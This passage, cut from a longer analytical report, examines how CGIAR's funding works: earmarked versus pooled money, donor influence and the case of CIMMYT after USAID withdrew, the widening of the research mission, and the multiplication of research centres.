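Earmarked money also takes more work to administer. Wadsworth wrote of "many hundreds of bilateral projects", each with its own donor to satisfy. The 2014 *Final Report from the Mid-Term Review Panel of the CGIAR Reform* quotes a donor who was hearing from centres that the transaction costs of such projects remained high. Nobody seems to have measured how much staff time they took. As a rough illustration, a centre that raises $5 million in twenty grants, and spends three weeks of a scientist's time on the proposal and reports for each, loses 60 weeks of research. A single $5 million grant might need a longer proposal, but it would be very unlikely to take 60 weeks.

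Overheads also use up flexible money, because donors often pay for a project's direct costs but only part of the accounting, buildings and computers it uses. The Gates Foundation, for example, caps overheads at 15 percent, according to CGIAR's *Windows 1 & 2 Budget for 2025* (2025). If a project has direct costs of $1 million and needs another $200,000 for overheads, a donor with a 15 percent cap pays $150,000 of the overheads, and the centre has to find the other $50,000 elsewhere. To accept twenty such projects, it needs $1 million of flexible money. CGIAR reports that its centres now recover their full costs in principle, though some donors' policies still hinder this.

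Research that takes longer than a grant probably suffers most. Suppose a new wheat variety takes twelve years to breed and each grant lasts three. The breeder needs three renewals, and if each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of getting all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. About half of such programmes would stop before farmers had anything to plant, even though donors were usually willing to renew. A pooled fund can bridge a gap between grants if it has reserves. CGIAR's reserve fund stood at $124.3 million at the start of 2024, but planners expected it to fall to $37.5 million by the start of 2026, and CGIAR can normally draw at most $10 million a year to make up for missing income.

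An endowment has partly freed genebanks from short-term funding. The Crop Trust, which raises money to conserve crop collections, had an endowment of $302.3 million in June 2026, according to its *Donors and Funding Status 30 June 2026* (2026). Spending an assumed 4 percent a year would provide about $12 million annually, a little under half of the genebanks' pooled budget. The whole endowment is earmarked for crop collections, but it is also about as long-term as funding gets, so the usual complaint about earmarks is partly about short contracts.

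### The case for earmarks

The best argument for earmarks is that donors would not give some of the money without them. An aid agency's forestry department can pay for research on trees, but it may have no authority to pay for research in general. The Mid-Term Review Panel accepted this argument in 2014. It called each donor "sovereign", saw no sign that this would change, and advised the funders to prioritize the total amount of money for good research over the balance between the windows.

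This affects how to read the misallocation formula. In the example, climate projects received $15 million more than the planner wanted. If the donor would otherwise have put that money into the pool, the earmark cost breeding $15 million. If the donor would otherwise have kept it, the budget without the earmark would have been $85 million, and breeding and genebanks would have been just as short. In that case, the only cost of the extra climate work is the overheads.

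After 2010, bilateral funding stayed at around $500 million a year while the fund grew, so much of the money in the fund was probably new. But in 2015 the United States moved about a third of its Window 2 money to Window 3, to pay for specific activities that it had previously supported through the programmes' shared budgets. This took money out of the pool without increasing total funding.

A second argument is that earmarks discipline weak programmes, because donors can take their money elsewhere. Britain did something like this in 2015, when it moved a large part of its Window 1 contribution to selected programmes after an independent review of their performance. Wadsworth also warned that Window 1 would not last if donors came to see it as a way to keep funding poor work.

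This sort of discipline works only if donors know which programmes are weak. Britain had a review to guide it, but earmarks often follow a subject's popularity. Wadsworth describes the climate and rice programmes as very successful, yet both attracted relatively little Window 2 money. Wheat, with one of the best records in CGIAR's history, missed its target for Window 3 and bilateral money by 62 percent. A funder who wanted to punish poor research would do better to pay for good reviews and have pooled money allocated according to them.

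### Paying donors to pool

The working group that met in 2025 looked for ways to make pooled giving more attractive. One way it suggested was to charge less on pooled money than on earmarked money, with rates of perhaps 1 percent on Window 1, 2 percent on Window 2, and 3 to 4 percent on Window 3 and bilateral money. On the 2026 figures, a 4 percent charge on earmarked grants would raise another $9.7 million, and the lower rate for Window 1 would lose about $1 million. The net gain would cover a little under half of the roughly $20 million that Window 1 now contributes to central services.

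Increasing the charge is difficult because a centre may have to pay it itself if its donor refuses. In 2024 CGIAR consulted the heads of 12 centres about raising it by half a percentage point to support the genebanks, and 11 objected. The group proposed to review the charge in 2026 and apply any change in the 2027 budget.

The other incentive was a seat on the Council. When deciding which donors qualified, CGIAR already counted each dollar in Window 1 three times and each dollar in Window 2 twice. A donor needed a weighted average of $10 million, so $3.33 million through Window 1 was enough. Since a donor could also qualify with $10 million in bilateral grants, the group considered requiring some Window 1 money from everyone who wanted a vote. The Council endorsed the group's final report in December 2025, according to CGIAR. At the same meeting, the funders approved a budget that still used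 Window 1 to pay for central services.

In June 2026, Fowler and Coffey went further and called on donors to give at least 75 percent of their regular CGIAR research contributions as general support "at the CGIAR or center level". They argue that flexible money lets scientists spend less time on fundraising and lets institutions take on a whole problem instead of a series of short projects. They say donors who cannot give general support should at least support established programmes.

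The phrase "or center level" would let a donor meet the target by giving everything to the rice institute's general budget. The institute's scientists would be freer to plan, but the common pool would gain nothing and genebanks elsewhere would be no safer. The proposal is closer to CGIAR's practice in the 1970s than to the fund of 2010.

It could also reduce total funding if donors applied it strictly. An agency might have $10 million that it can give freely and $30 million from country programmes that it can spend only on named projects. To make general support 75 percent of its giving, it would have to cut the projects to $3.3 million, and CGIAR would receive $13.3 million instead of $40 million. Fowler and Coffey may have chosen the word "regular" to exempt such money, but then an agency could comply without changing anything by deciding that its projects were not regular contributions.

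## How much power did the largest donors gain?

A donor that earmarks its money chooses what some of CGIAR's scientists work on. It may also have a vote on the Council, and everyone who relies on its money knows that it could stop paying. The experience of CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre in Mexico, suggests that the power to stop paying matters most.

### Influence and capture

Every funder influences what researchers do. If a government pays for research on drought-tolerant maize, researchers do more of it, which is fine if farmers need that maize. This influence is donor capture only if the research serves the donor at the expense of the mission.

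A rich country might persuade a centre to breed wheat that resists a disease on that country's own farms. If the same disease attacks wheat in Ethiopia, the work serves both the donor's interest and the centre's mission. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the donor's money or pressure changed the centre's work, that the new work served poor farmers less well than the work it displaced, and that people who objected, such as the centre's board or national research institutes, could not reverse the change. A single bad grant that the board refuses to renew would not count as capture.

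A donor with a big share of the budget or a seat on the Council has the means to capture a centre. Critics of CGIAR's donors often treat that share or seat as proof of capture.

### Seats on the Council

CGIAR lists 24 voting members of its Council. Western governments and the European Commission hold 14 of the seats. The Gates Foundation, the World Bank, the African Development Bank, India and the United Arab Emirates have one each. Regional groups of developing countries hold the other five. Nigeria currently votes for sub-Saharan Africa, with Kenya as its alternate.

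A donor that contributes enough to get a seat has one vote, about 4 percent of the total, no matter how much more it gives. The funders agreed in 2016 to allocate their seats by level of contribution, according to a report that CGIAR (2023) commissioned from an outside panel. The 14 Western members would have a majority if they voted together, though their choices of funding windows showed that they often want different things.

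Some funders hold other roles that give them extra influence. The World Bank has a vote and is also trustee of the trust fund. The Council's chair, who has no vote, holds a post in the same World Bank department as the Bank's voting member. The committee that advises the Council on evaluation and impact has eight members. Five come from European governments, one from the Gates Foundation, one from the World Bank and one from sub-Saharan Africa. Its members have some say over what evidence the Council sees about the research they pay for.

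Seats are also slow to reflect changes in funding. CGIAR's *System Council Funder / Temporary Voting Seat Reconciliation* (2025) set out who would have funder seats from 2026, based on what donors gave between 2022 and 2024. The United States came first on the list, though it had begun cutting its aid almost a year earlier. A note beside its entry explained that its seat awaited a decision by the US government. An earlier version of CGIAR's members' list left the United States out, but the current one includes it. The United States sent three delegates to the Council's June 2026 meeting, according to CGIAR's *Chair’s Summary* (2026).

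Mexico, by contrast, attends only as an invited guest. It hosts CIMMYT, and a Mexican state fund gave the centre $21.0 million in 2024, according to CIMMYT's *Financial statements and Independent auditor's report* (2025). That was a tenth of CIMMYT's grants, but Mexico had given very little in the previous two years.

### Who ran the centres

A centre's board appoints its director and approves its budget. In the mid-1990s, men from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia made up 85 percent of board chairs and directors, according to *‘One CGIAR’ with Two Tiers of Influence?*, a July 2020 IPS article by IPES-Food, a panel of experts critical of industrial farming. The article gives no source for the figure.

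If the figure is right, a very narrow group ran the centres, and three of the four countries were among CGIAR's founding donors or close to them. That isn't evidence that the men took instructions from their home governments. An Australian plant breeder who chairs a board in Kenya may never speak to the Australian aid agency. But people with similar training tend to agree about which problems are interesting, and a donor who shares their views doesn't need to instruct them.

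CGIAR has since recruited more women and more people from developing countries. IPES-Food replied that many of the recruits had close ties to Northern universities and donor-led partnerships. It also found that only seven of the 22 members of the group managing CGIAR's reform in 2020 were from developing countries.

CIMMYT's board now has up to twelve voting members. Mexico's government appoints one, and its agriculture secretary is honorary chair, but CIMMYT mentions no seat reserved for USAID or the Gates Foundation. Donors may have more influence over such boards through CGIAR's central bodies. Interviewees told the 2023 panel that host countries were worried about the growing influence of CGIAR's own appointees on centre boards. The reform of June 2026 put centre chairs on CGIAR's board, which gives centres some influence over it.

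### What the 2023 panel found

CGIAR's board appointed the panel in 2022 to advise it on working with the "global South", meaning low- and middle-income countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Uma Lele and Namanga Ngongi led the panel. In September and October 2022 it sent about 1,000 people a questionnaire about One CGIAR, a reform intended to bring the centres under more central management. Almost 250 people replied.

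The table gives the results for the three largest groups. Each cell has the percentages who were satisfied or very satisfied, somewhat satisfied, and not satisfied. The rest answered "do not know".

| Group (share of replies) | Global South's voice in the reform | Its ownership of the agenda | Its influence on priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current partners (27%) | 35 / 29 / 24 | 37 / 25 / 14 | 47 / 23 / 12 |
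| Potential partners (46%) | 25 / 29 / 22 | 19 / 27 / 19 | 15 / 25 / 22 |
| CGIAR staff and board members (18%) | 24 / 31 / 31 | 16 / 50 / 18 | 21 / 34 / 24 |

The panel counted "somewhat satisfied" as a poor result, so it found more dissatisfaction than satisfaction on almost every question. If all five groups are weighted by their share of replies, about 27 percent of respondents were satisfied with the global South's voice in the reform, 31 percent were somewhat satisfied and 25 percent were not satisfied. If "somewhat satisfied" is instead counted as mild approval, most respondents approved.

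Current partners, who include university researchers and officials from host countries, were the most satisfied group, with nearly half satisfied with the global South's influence on priorities. People within CGIAR were more critical, perhaps because they had seen more of the process. The panel also asked who had been invited to give advice on the reform. Among CGIAR staff and board members, 85 percent had, as had 78 percent of the roughly ten donor respondents, compared with 42 percent of current partners and 30 percent of potential partners.

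The survey does not measure opinion in the global South, because the panel grouped people by their relationship with CGIAR rather than by where they lived. Three quarters of those who received the questionnaire did not answer. The panel's 30 interviews included seven current CGIAR managers and only one leader of a national research system.

Even so, the interviews fit with the written comments. People said that CGIAR had consulted them and then ignored their concerns. The panel recommended changing the Council's rules on membership and related contributions so that China, India, Brazil and South Africa could take part as major research countries in their own right. India now has its own seat, while the other three belong to regional groups. The panel's findings are fair evidence that people outside the donor circle struggled to change decisions. But the panel did not examine whether research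 had moved away from CGIAR's mission, so its findings cannot establish capture.

### The charge against the Gates Foundation

Critics target the Gates Foundation more often than any other donor. Africa Is Country's *The external domination of Africa’s agricultural future*, an opinion piece, complains that the foundation has the same vote as all of sub-Saharan Africa. It reports that between 2007 and 2010, Gates money rose from nothing to about 30 percent of revenue at ICRISAT, the centre for dryland crops such as sorghum and millet. It also argues that basing votes on cash ignores the seeds in CGIAR's genebanks that farmers gave for free.

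The article's best example comes from Zimbabwe, where ICRISAT used to give smallholders the first seed of its new varieties to multiply and sell. In 2010, without explaining why, it began making them bid for the seed against commercial companies. This could be evidence of capture, because it moved a benefit from poor farmers to firms. But the article shows only that the change came after the Gates Foundation's funding had grown, not that the foundation asked for it or knew about it.

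IPES-Food makes a more direct allegation about the 2020 proposal to merge the centres into one legal entity. It names the Gates Foundation, the World Bank and the American and British governments as the main sponsors. They had promised a larger budget if the merger went through, and centres that resisted had "allegedly been threatened with budget cuts". According to unnamed insiders, governments and research institutes in the global South mostly opposed the plan. If this is all true, a few donors used money to overrule the people CGIAR is supposed to serve. The forestry and agroforestry centres voted against the merger anyway.

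Defenders of the Gates Foundation and the Western governments reply that these donors paid when others did not. CIMMYT's accounts support this claim for the Gates Foundation. It gave the centre $49.2 million in 2022 and $40.9 million in 2023, according to CIMMYT's *2023 Financial Statements* (2025), and $42.1 million in 2024. India, where CIMMYT's wheat helped to end food shortages, gave $1.2 million in 2023.

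Donors gained influence by paying reliably, but whether they captured CGIAR depends on what they paid for. In 2023 all of the Gates Foundation's money for CIMMYT went to 16 named projects, with total budgets of $205.8 million. The largest was for breeding maize and wheat faster. Others were for searching genebanks for useful genes, raising the zinc content of wheat, and giving early warning of wheat diseases. Three projects used gene editing, which some critics of the foundation dislike, but they made up only 5 percent of the total.

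CIMMYT was founded to improve maize and wheat, so it would probably have wanted to do most of this work anyway. That counts against capture, at least at this centre. IPES-Food would disagree, because it thinks CGIAR should put much more effort into agroecology, which relies more on crop diversity and natural processes than on purchased inputs. It reports that CGIAR's programmes met less than 20 percent of its indicators for such research. But CGIAR was breeding high-yielding crops decades before the Gates Foundation began funding it, so the foundation may have reinforced this preference without causing it.

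### The American withdrawal

In 2023, American public and private donors gave CIMMYT $80.7 million of its $135.1 million in grants, or 60 percent, according to Agro & Food Processing's *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security*. All but about $3 million of the American money came from the Gates Foundation and USAID. Only USAID withdrew, so the two should be treated as separate donors.

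CIMMYT's dependence on USAID was recent. The agency gave it $14.8 million in 2022, $36.6 million in 2023 and $83.2 million in 2024. More than half of the increase in 2023 came from two projects, one in Southern Africa (budget $50 million) and one on Sudan's food system ($57 million). By comparison, USAID's grant for stress-tolerant maize was $6.8 million over six years. Much of the new money was for specific countries and would end with the projects.

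The Trump administration froze foreign aid early in 2025 and then dismantled USAID. The agency had been spending about $150 million a year on agricultural science, according to the Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026). About a third of that money went to 17 laboratories at American universities, and 16 of them received orders to stop work. The soybean laboratory at the University of Illinois, which was breeding higher-yielding varieties for West Africa, closed and laid off 30 people.

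In accounts signed in July 2025, CIMMYT reported that it was in good financial health and set aside $4.5 million for costs such as severance pay. By January 2026, its leaders were warning that it might not survive another year without new funding. According to the Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (2026), it had lost about 40 percent of its budget, or $80 million, as other donors also cut back. CIMMYT's director, Bram Govaerts, put the gap left by the United States at $60 million, a figure that may leave out the other donors' cuts.

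The Fence Post's *Mexican official pleads with US to fund Borlaug’s CIMMYT* quotes a Mexican official as saying that the cuts affected the work of 500 researchers. Govaerts was especially worried about the surveillance systems that detect new crop diseases, which he said would shut down by the end of the year without more money. Wheat rust can spread across continents, and CIMMYT supplied India with resistant wheat after a dangerous strain, Ug99, appeared in 1999.

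Few others offered to fill the gap. Govaerts asked India to give more. An executive at Bayer, the world's largest seed company, said everybody, including Bayer, relied on CIMMYT to catch new diseases early. CIMMYT's accounts show $37,000 from Bayer's Mexican subsidiary in 2022 and nothing in 2023.

Govaerts reported more visits from Chinese scientists, companies and officials during 2025, and Mexican officials said that China might want to move CIMMYT closer to China in return for its support. Such a demand would have been a clear attempt to use funding to gain control. However, the officials who described it were asking Washington for money and had good reason to mention China.

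The claim won US funding, whether or not it was true. In November 2025 the State Department told Congress that Chinese funding could give China access to valuable data, and promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. The US ambassador later announced an award of $40 million, which may or may not include the $32 million, according to Mexico News Daily's *US invests $40 million in Mexican agricultural research center*. Even if CIMMYT could spend all $40 million in one year, the award would replace less than half of what USAID gave in 2024.

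The reasons for giving had changed too. The ambassador said that the award would reinforce "American leadership in agricultural science" and that nearly 60 percent of American wheat land benefits from CIMMYT's varieties. *Inside the 'America First' makeover of a global hunger program* (Horn-Muller, 2026) reported a similar change in the remaining university programme.

CIMMYT says it will spend the award on drought- and heat-tolerant crops, its seed collection, digital tools and disease surveillance. All of these fit its mission, so the award isn't evidence of capture. If the United States made later payments conditional on, say, refusing seed to Chinese breeders, and CIMMYT agreed, that would be evidence. CIMMYT's seed collection is meant to be open to everyone, but a centre that badly needs the next payment would find it hard to refuse such a condition.

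### Why dependence can matter more than votes

A simple way to measure dependence is to ask how long a centre's free reserves could replace its largest donor:

months of cover = 12 × free reserves / largest donor's annual grants

USAID gave CIMMYT $83.2 million in 2024. At the end of that year, CIMMYT had $43.4 million in reserves not set aside for other purposes, enough to replace USAID's funding at that rate for about six months.

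| Year | CIMMYT's grants | Gates Foundation | USAID | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $121.2 million | $49.2 million (41%) | $14.8 million (12%) | 10 |
| 2023 | $135.1 million | $40.9 million (30%) | $36.6 million (27%) | 13 |
| 2024 | $211.2 million | $42.1 million (20%) | $83.2 million (39%) | 6 |

The calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because some costs stop when a grant stops. CIMMYT passed $67.2 million to collaborators in 2024, and it would not have to keep paying partners on a cancelled project. But it would still have to pay for its laboratories, its genebank and many of its staff.

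USAID's grants to CIMMYT grew more than fivefold in two years, while America's vote on the Council stayed the same. The other 23 members could defeat that vote, but a donor can withdraw its money without anyone's permission. It may never have to threaten to do so, because a director with six months of reserves will consider what the largest donor would like before proposing a project. This influence is very hard to detect, since minutes don't record the proposals that directors decided not to make.

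There is no sign that USAID used its position at CIMMYT this way. It withdrew because the administration was cutting foreign aid in general, not as a bargaining move, and it is not clear that CIMMYT could have saved the grants by making concessions about its research. A centre can therefore suffer badly from depending on a donor that never tried to capture it.

CIMMYT depended on USAID more than CGIAR as a whole did. The $180 million that USAID withdrew was about 18 percent of CGIAR's budget of roughly $1 billion, but USAID provided 39 percent of CIMMYT's funding. USAID would always have complied with a rule limiting each donor to a quarter of CGIAR's total budget, so the rule would not have prevented CIMMYT's loss.

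## Why did CGIAR's goals keep widening?

A centre that depends too heavily on one donor can look for others, but new donors often want research on new subjects. This is one reason CGIAR's goals have widened for fifty years. Another is that the early work on crops left real problems behind, and research could help with some of them.

### From food production to food systems

The table shows how CGIAR's mission has changed. The wording up to 1998 comes from annexes to the World Bank's evaluation of CGIAR. The 2019 entry is based on a description by MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations. The current wording comes from CGIAR's (2024) research plan for 2025–2030.

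| Date | Mission |
|---|---|
| 1977 | To "increase food production in the food-deficit countries" |
| Mid-1980s | "Increasing sustainable food production" so that poor people are better nourished and better off |
| 1990 | "Sustainable improvements in the productivity of agriculture, forestry and fisheries" |
| 1995 | "Promoting sustainable agriculture for food security" |
| 1998 | "Food security and poverty eradication", through research, partnerships, training and policy support |
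| 2019 | Less poverty, better food and nutrition security, and healthier natural resources and ecosystems |
| Current | "The positive transformation of food, land, and water systems in a climate crisis" |

CGIAR's mission widened overall, although the 1995 version dropped forestry and fisheries. Under the 1977 mission, managers could turn down a study of women's earnings or forest policy as out of scope, while the current mission would cover almost any research connected with food.

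CGIAR began to widen its research early. Rural 21 (2021) describes how the research grew from rice, wheat and maize to crops such as cassava, chickpea and potato, and then to livestock, water, policy and services for national research institutes.

The plan for 2025–2030 has eight science programmes, on subjects including breeding, climate, diets and government policy. A ninth, "Scaling for Impact", is meant to bring innovations into wide use. Three "accelerators" support the programmes with training, digital tools and work on gender equality, and CGIAR has since made the genebanks a fourth. They all serve five "impact areas": nutrition and food security, poverty and jobs, gender and social inclusion, climate, and the environment.

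This structure replaced 32 research initiatives and five platforms, but CGIAR moved the continuing research into the new programmes, so the number of headings fell much more than the number of subjects.

### How a subject gets in and stays

Environmental concern was growing in donor countries in the 1980s, and in 1989 CGIAR committed itself to a new subject, forestry research. Its scientific advisers recommended a single centre for forests and trees on farms, because the causes of deforestation involved both. Canada, which had helped set up an existing centre for trees on farms, strongly resisted adding forestry to that centre's work. European donors wanted a separate forestry institute. CGIAR decided to support both the existing centre and a new institute for forestry.

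Wilfried Thalwitz, who chaired CGIAR at the time, later told the World Bank's evaluators that he had disagreed with the expansion. He thought CGIAR was spreading itself too thin, but political pressure left him little choice. CGIAR's members had generally assumed that new subjects would bring new money. Most of that money never came, so the new subjects competed with crop breeding for the existing funds.

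Once CGIAR has taken on a subject, some scientists build careers in it and some donors can point to it at home, so both have strong reasons to defend it. The benefit of closing it is spread across all of CGIAR's other subjects. CGIAR also made decisions by consensus, so, as the World Bank's evaluators put it, "every member effectively has a veto". A donor could usually get a subject added, but closing one required the agreement of its supporters.

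Two changes in the funding rules after a financial crisis in 1993–94 made it even easier to add subjects. The World Bank had been filling the gaps that other donors left in the agreed plan, but it now began matching whatever they gave, so its money reinforced their preferences instead of offsetting them. Suppose the plan sets aside $10 million each for wheat and forestry, and other donors give $7 million for wheat and $10 million for forestry. Under the old rule, the Bank would add $3 million for wheat, bringing both to $10 million. If it instead adds 15 percent to every gift (an assumed rate), wheat gets $8.05 million and forestry gets $11.5 million.

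CGIAR also redefined its "agreed research agenda" to include projects that donors wanted but its scientific advisers had given lower priority. The projects did not have to change, and donors could now say they were supporting the common plan.

Some of the pressure to widen CGIAR's goals came from outside. Crop breeding had become unpopular with voters in some donor countries, who associated it with the harms of the Green Revolution and later with genetic engineering. Many developing countries had also neglected their own research institutes, so donors asked CGIAR's centres to do local work that those institutes should have done.

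### The advisers' loss of influence

The Technical Advisory Committee, an expert panel that CGIAR's founders appointed in 1971, used to recommend how to divide money among centres, programmes and activities. It also monitored budgets and reviewed the centres' work. Donors did not have to follow its advice, but the World Bank used its priorities to decide which funding gaps to fill. When the Bank switched to matching other donors' contributions, the committee lost its main influence over funding.

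The committee had not always resisted new subjects, and had itself proposed the 1990 mission statement, which added forestry and fisheries. But it could at least rank subjects by priority and expect some funding to follow its ranking.

In 2001 CGIAR replaced its Technical Advisory Committee with an interim Science Council. The World Bank's evaluators expected the new council to concentrate on scientific quality and to have "a small, if any, role" in setting priorities and allocating money. They recommended giving it authority to set priorities for all of CGIAR and to monitor how the centres spent their money.

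After further reforms, the job now belongs to the Independent Science for Development Council (ISDC), which advises the funders on strategy and priorities and reviews proposals before they receive money (Smith, *Report and Planning Discussion*, 2024). *IAES, ISDC and SPIA 3-Year Summary Report Inception to Date* (2024), by CGIAR's Independent Advisory and Evaluation Service, sets out the principle that ISDC neither funds nor carries out CGIAR's research. This is meant to keep its advice independent, but it also means that ISDC has no money of its own to redirect.

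ISDC can still make managers answer its criticisms. When the funders approved the new programmes in December 2024, they asked ISDC to review the detailed plans. ISDC delivered its reviews in August 2025, managers responded with an action plan, and the funders endorsed the action plan in October.

### What the World Bank's evaluators found

The best figures on how the wider goals changed the mix of research come from the World Bank's evaluation, first published in 2003 and revised in 2004. The evaluators calculated how inflation-adjusted spending on each type of work changed between 1992 and 2001. The last column shows their yearly rates compounded over those nine years.

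| Type of work | Average change per year | Change over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing productivity | −6.5% | −45% |
| Strengthening national research institutes | −0.8% | −7% |
| Saving biodiversity | +2.7% | +27% |
| Improving policies and protecting the environment | +3.1% | +32% |
| CGIAR's total funding | −1.8% | −15% |

One chapter dates the fall in productivity research from 1994 instead of 1992, which would make the total drop 38 percent. Either way, this research shrank much faster than the budget. Over the same nine years, the earmarked share of CGIAR's funding rose from 36 to 57 percent.

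The evaluators thought CGIAR was right to respond to the damage that intensive farming had done to soil and water, but they objected that much of the new research was too local for an international body. A rust-resistant wheat variety is a global public good because its benefits cross borders, cannot easily be withheld, and are not used up as more farmers grow it. Research on how to manage the soil of one hillside may be just as good scientifically, but it mainly helps the people who live nearby, and national institutes could usually do it more cheaply.

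They also found very little evidence about the effects of the newer work. Of the research on policy, natural resources and social science, only the work of CGIAR's food policy institute was reviewed regularly.

World Bank management replied that calling CGIAR "less focused" might be too sweeping. Several outside expert panels had urged CGIAR to work on natural resources, with the full support of donors and developing countries. But management agreed that the centres might contribute less to global public goods if they became too involved in local development.

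The figures cannot show whether the newer subjects took money from breeding. The evaluators thought this seemed to have happened, but acknowledged that donors might not have given that money to breeding anyway.

### The choices of autumn 2025

CGIAR had to decide what to cut when its pooled budget shrank in 2025. Managers said they would start "from a clean slate" (CGIAR, 2025), and this exercise included the formula that allocates untied money according to projected impact. Each programme also chose a few measures of success, such as farm incomes or the number of people who can afford a healthy diet, and used them to pick priority countries.

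The pooled budget for programmes and accelerators fell 19 percent from its revised 2025 level. Funding for breeding fell 40 percent, while funding rose 26 percent for climate, 33 percent for digital tools and 4 percent for gender equality.

Climate's funding rose only because donors earmarked an extra $3.6 million for it, while its untied money fell slightly. The digital and gender accelerators gained because managers guaranteed each at least 5 percent of the total.

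Managers also guaranteed each of the nine programmes at least 60 percent of its 2025 budget. Breeding received exactly 60 percent, which implies that the impact formula alone would have cut it further. This is odd, because breeding has the best measured returns of CGIAR's work.

The model behind the formula may be part of the explanation. It uses each programme's own targets for 2030, so a programme with optimistic targets can look more effective than one with cautious targets. It also holds food prices fixed, so it leaves out what poor people gain and farmers lose when food gets cheaper. CGIAR acknowledges that such omissions could make the estimates too high or too low.

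Breeding gets a larger share of the money donors give to their own projects than of the pooled budget. When CGIAR matched the centres' larger Window 3 and bilateral projects to its programmes, breeding accounted for 21 percent of the projects' total value, compared with 12 percent of the 2026 pooled budget. Earmarking has helped to widen CGIAR's goals, but it also protects breeding, which was part of CGIAR's original work.

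The exercise did narrow the list of priority countries, which are those CGIAR hopes to benefit, from more than 100 to 57, but CGIAR still planned work in 93. No programme closed. The climate programme stopped climate-risk analysis that had no definite user, but it added research on links between climate and health. The gender accelerator added youth as an area of work. Breeding added nothing, and some of its lower-priority projects received no pooled money.

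ISDC wrote in its August review that "a patchwork of funder-driven priorities" had turned CGIAR's research into "everything related to food and agriculture". It urged CGIAR to phase out low-impact projects, hand some work to partners, and consider whether some centres or programmes had completed their missions.

CGIAR's Independent Science for Development Council was more polite about the autumn exercise. In its *Brief Primer on Tools to Prioritize a Research and Innovation Portfolio* (2025), the council welcomed the progress but wanted less subjective measures of "development needs" and "demand". It also wanted a check for duplication across all the programmes, and asked whether the five impact areas were equally important. CGIAR had not updated its strategy since 2020, and was still working out what it does better than other organisations. But the council described all the current areas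 of work as "relevant and important", and named none that CGIAR should close.

### Mission creep or overdue repair?

The harshest recent criticism comes from the Food Security Leadership Council and the Crawford Fund, the two organisations that Fowler and Coffey lead. In *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research*, they accuse CGIAR of "mission creep" that dilutes scarce resources. They say that work outside the core mission has had limited impact, but give no figures. They want CGIAR to concentrate on "sustainable productivity growth" and make measurable productivity gains a condition of all its work.

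They define sustainable productivity fairly broadly, as getting more output from the same inputs while reducing harm to the environment and to human health, including nutrition. Research on saving irrigation water would qualify, and so would breeding wheat with more zinc. The disagreement is about work that may never raise a harvest, such as research on consumers' diets or women's rights to land.

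They also argue that productivity gains in farming generally reduce poverty two to three times as much as gains in industry or services. This is a good reason to fund agriculture, but it does not show that breeding helps poor people more than research on nutrition or policy would.

CGIAR's defenders say that larger harvests left some problems unsolved and that intensive farming worsened others, such as water pollution. About three billion people cannot afford a healthy diet, according to CGIAR. Women often have less control over land and water than men do, and a woman without land gains little from better seed.

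CGIAR adds that food production is a smaller problem than it used to be. Depending on the model, world food demand grew by 62 or 71 percent between 1990 and 2020, but should grow by only 27 or 32 percent between 2020 and 2050. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, projected growth is 90 or 105 percent. The forecast therefore supports a wider mission much better in Latin America than in sub-Saharan Africa, which has 24 of CGIAR's 57 priority countries.

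Some of the newer research may also make breeding more effective. African farmers rejected early varieties partly because of their taste and texture, and a survey of what people wanted to eat might have saved years of work. The World Bank's evaluators cited a CGIAR conference on social science that made a similar argument and also concluded that CGIAR's social science was weak.

To decide between the two sides, a funder would need to know what the next dollar achieves in each kind of research, and where the money would otherwise have gone. Ignoring overheads, a new subject is worth adding if:

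benefit per dollar of the new work > a × benefit per dollar of breeding

Here *a* is the share of the new money that donors would otherwise have given to breeding. Suppose another dollar of breeding produces $6 of benefits and a dollar of nutrition research produces $3. Adding nutrition is worthwhile if less than half of its money would otherwise have gone to breeding. If all of it would have, each dollar moved reduces benefits by $3.

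The ten-to-one return on breeding is an average over past work, and the next dollar may earn less. Most of the newer subjects don't even have a reliable average. CGIAR could get better evidence by randomly giving some districts new seed and others the same seed plus advice on diet, then comparing what children eat several years later. Policy research is harder to test this way, because a country has only one government. Funders would have to decide for themselves how much extra household income is worth as much as a fairer split of earnings within the household, because no experiment can determine that.

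The value of *a* may have been high in the early 1990s, when CGIAR took on new subjects and most of the expected money did not come. But donor support for breeding was also falling at the time, and donors might have given even less if CGIAR had worked only on breeding. Checking whether donors switch to breeding or leave when CGIAR closes a subject would give a better estimate.

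## Why did the centres multiply, and why was it so hard to unite them?

When CGIAR took on a new subject, it often added a centre to work on it. Closing a centre is much harder than dropping a subject, because a centre has a board, a staff, a campus and a legal existence in its host country. CGIAR had four centres in 1971 and 18 by 1993. Since then its funders have repeatedly tried to bring the centres under common management, usually by adding a new body above them.

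### From four centres to eighteen

| Date | Centres | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4 | Rice; wheat and maize; tropical farming in Nigeria and in Colombia |
| 1976 | 11 | Added potatoes, dryland crops, dry areas, West African rice, crop genetic resources, and two livestock centres |
| About 1980 | 13 | Added food policy and advice to national research institutes |
| 1993 | 18 | Added forestry, agroforestry, irrigation, fish and bananas |
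| 1994 | 16 | Livestock centres merged; banana network joined the genetic resources centre |
| 2004 | 15 | Centre advising national institutes closed |

*CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?* (McCalla, 2014) covers much of this history. Alex McCalla, an economist, chaired CGIAR's Technical Advisory Committee and later CIMMYT's board, so he had a stake in some of the fights he describes. He wrote the paper for the Gates Foundation, which chose not to publish it but allowed him to.

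Most of the centres added in the 1970s grew out of work that the Rockefeller or Ford Foundation had already started, and money was plentiful. By the mid-1970s costs were rising by more than 30 percent a year, and a 1976 review advised CGIAR to slow down. CGIAR waited three years before adding more centres. Money was tighter in the 1980s, and by Rural 21's count there were still 13 centres in 1983.

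When funding stalled, a new chair proposed expanding CGIAR to bring in more money. Ten institutes and networks already worked on subjects such as irrigation, fish and agroforestry, and he expected them to bring their donors with them. CGIAR admitted four of them, along with its new forestry centre. It would also have admitted a vegetable centre in Taiwan, but China blocked it. The extra money did not come, and by 1992 the centres needed $332 million but donors had pledged only $251 million, according to Özgediz's history of CGIAR.

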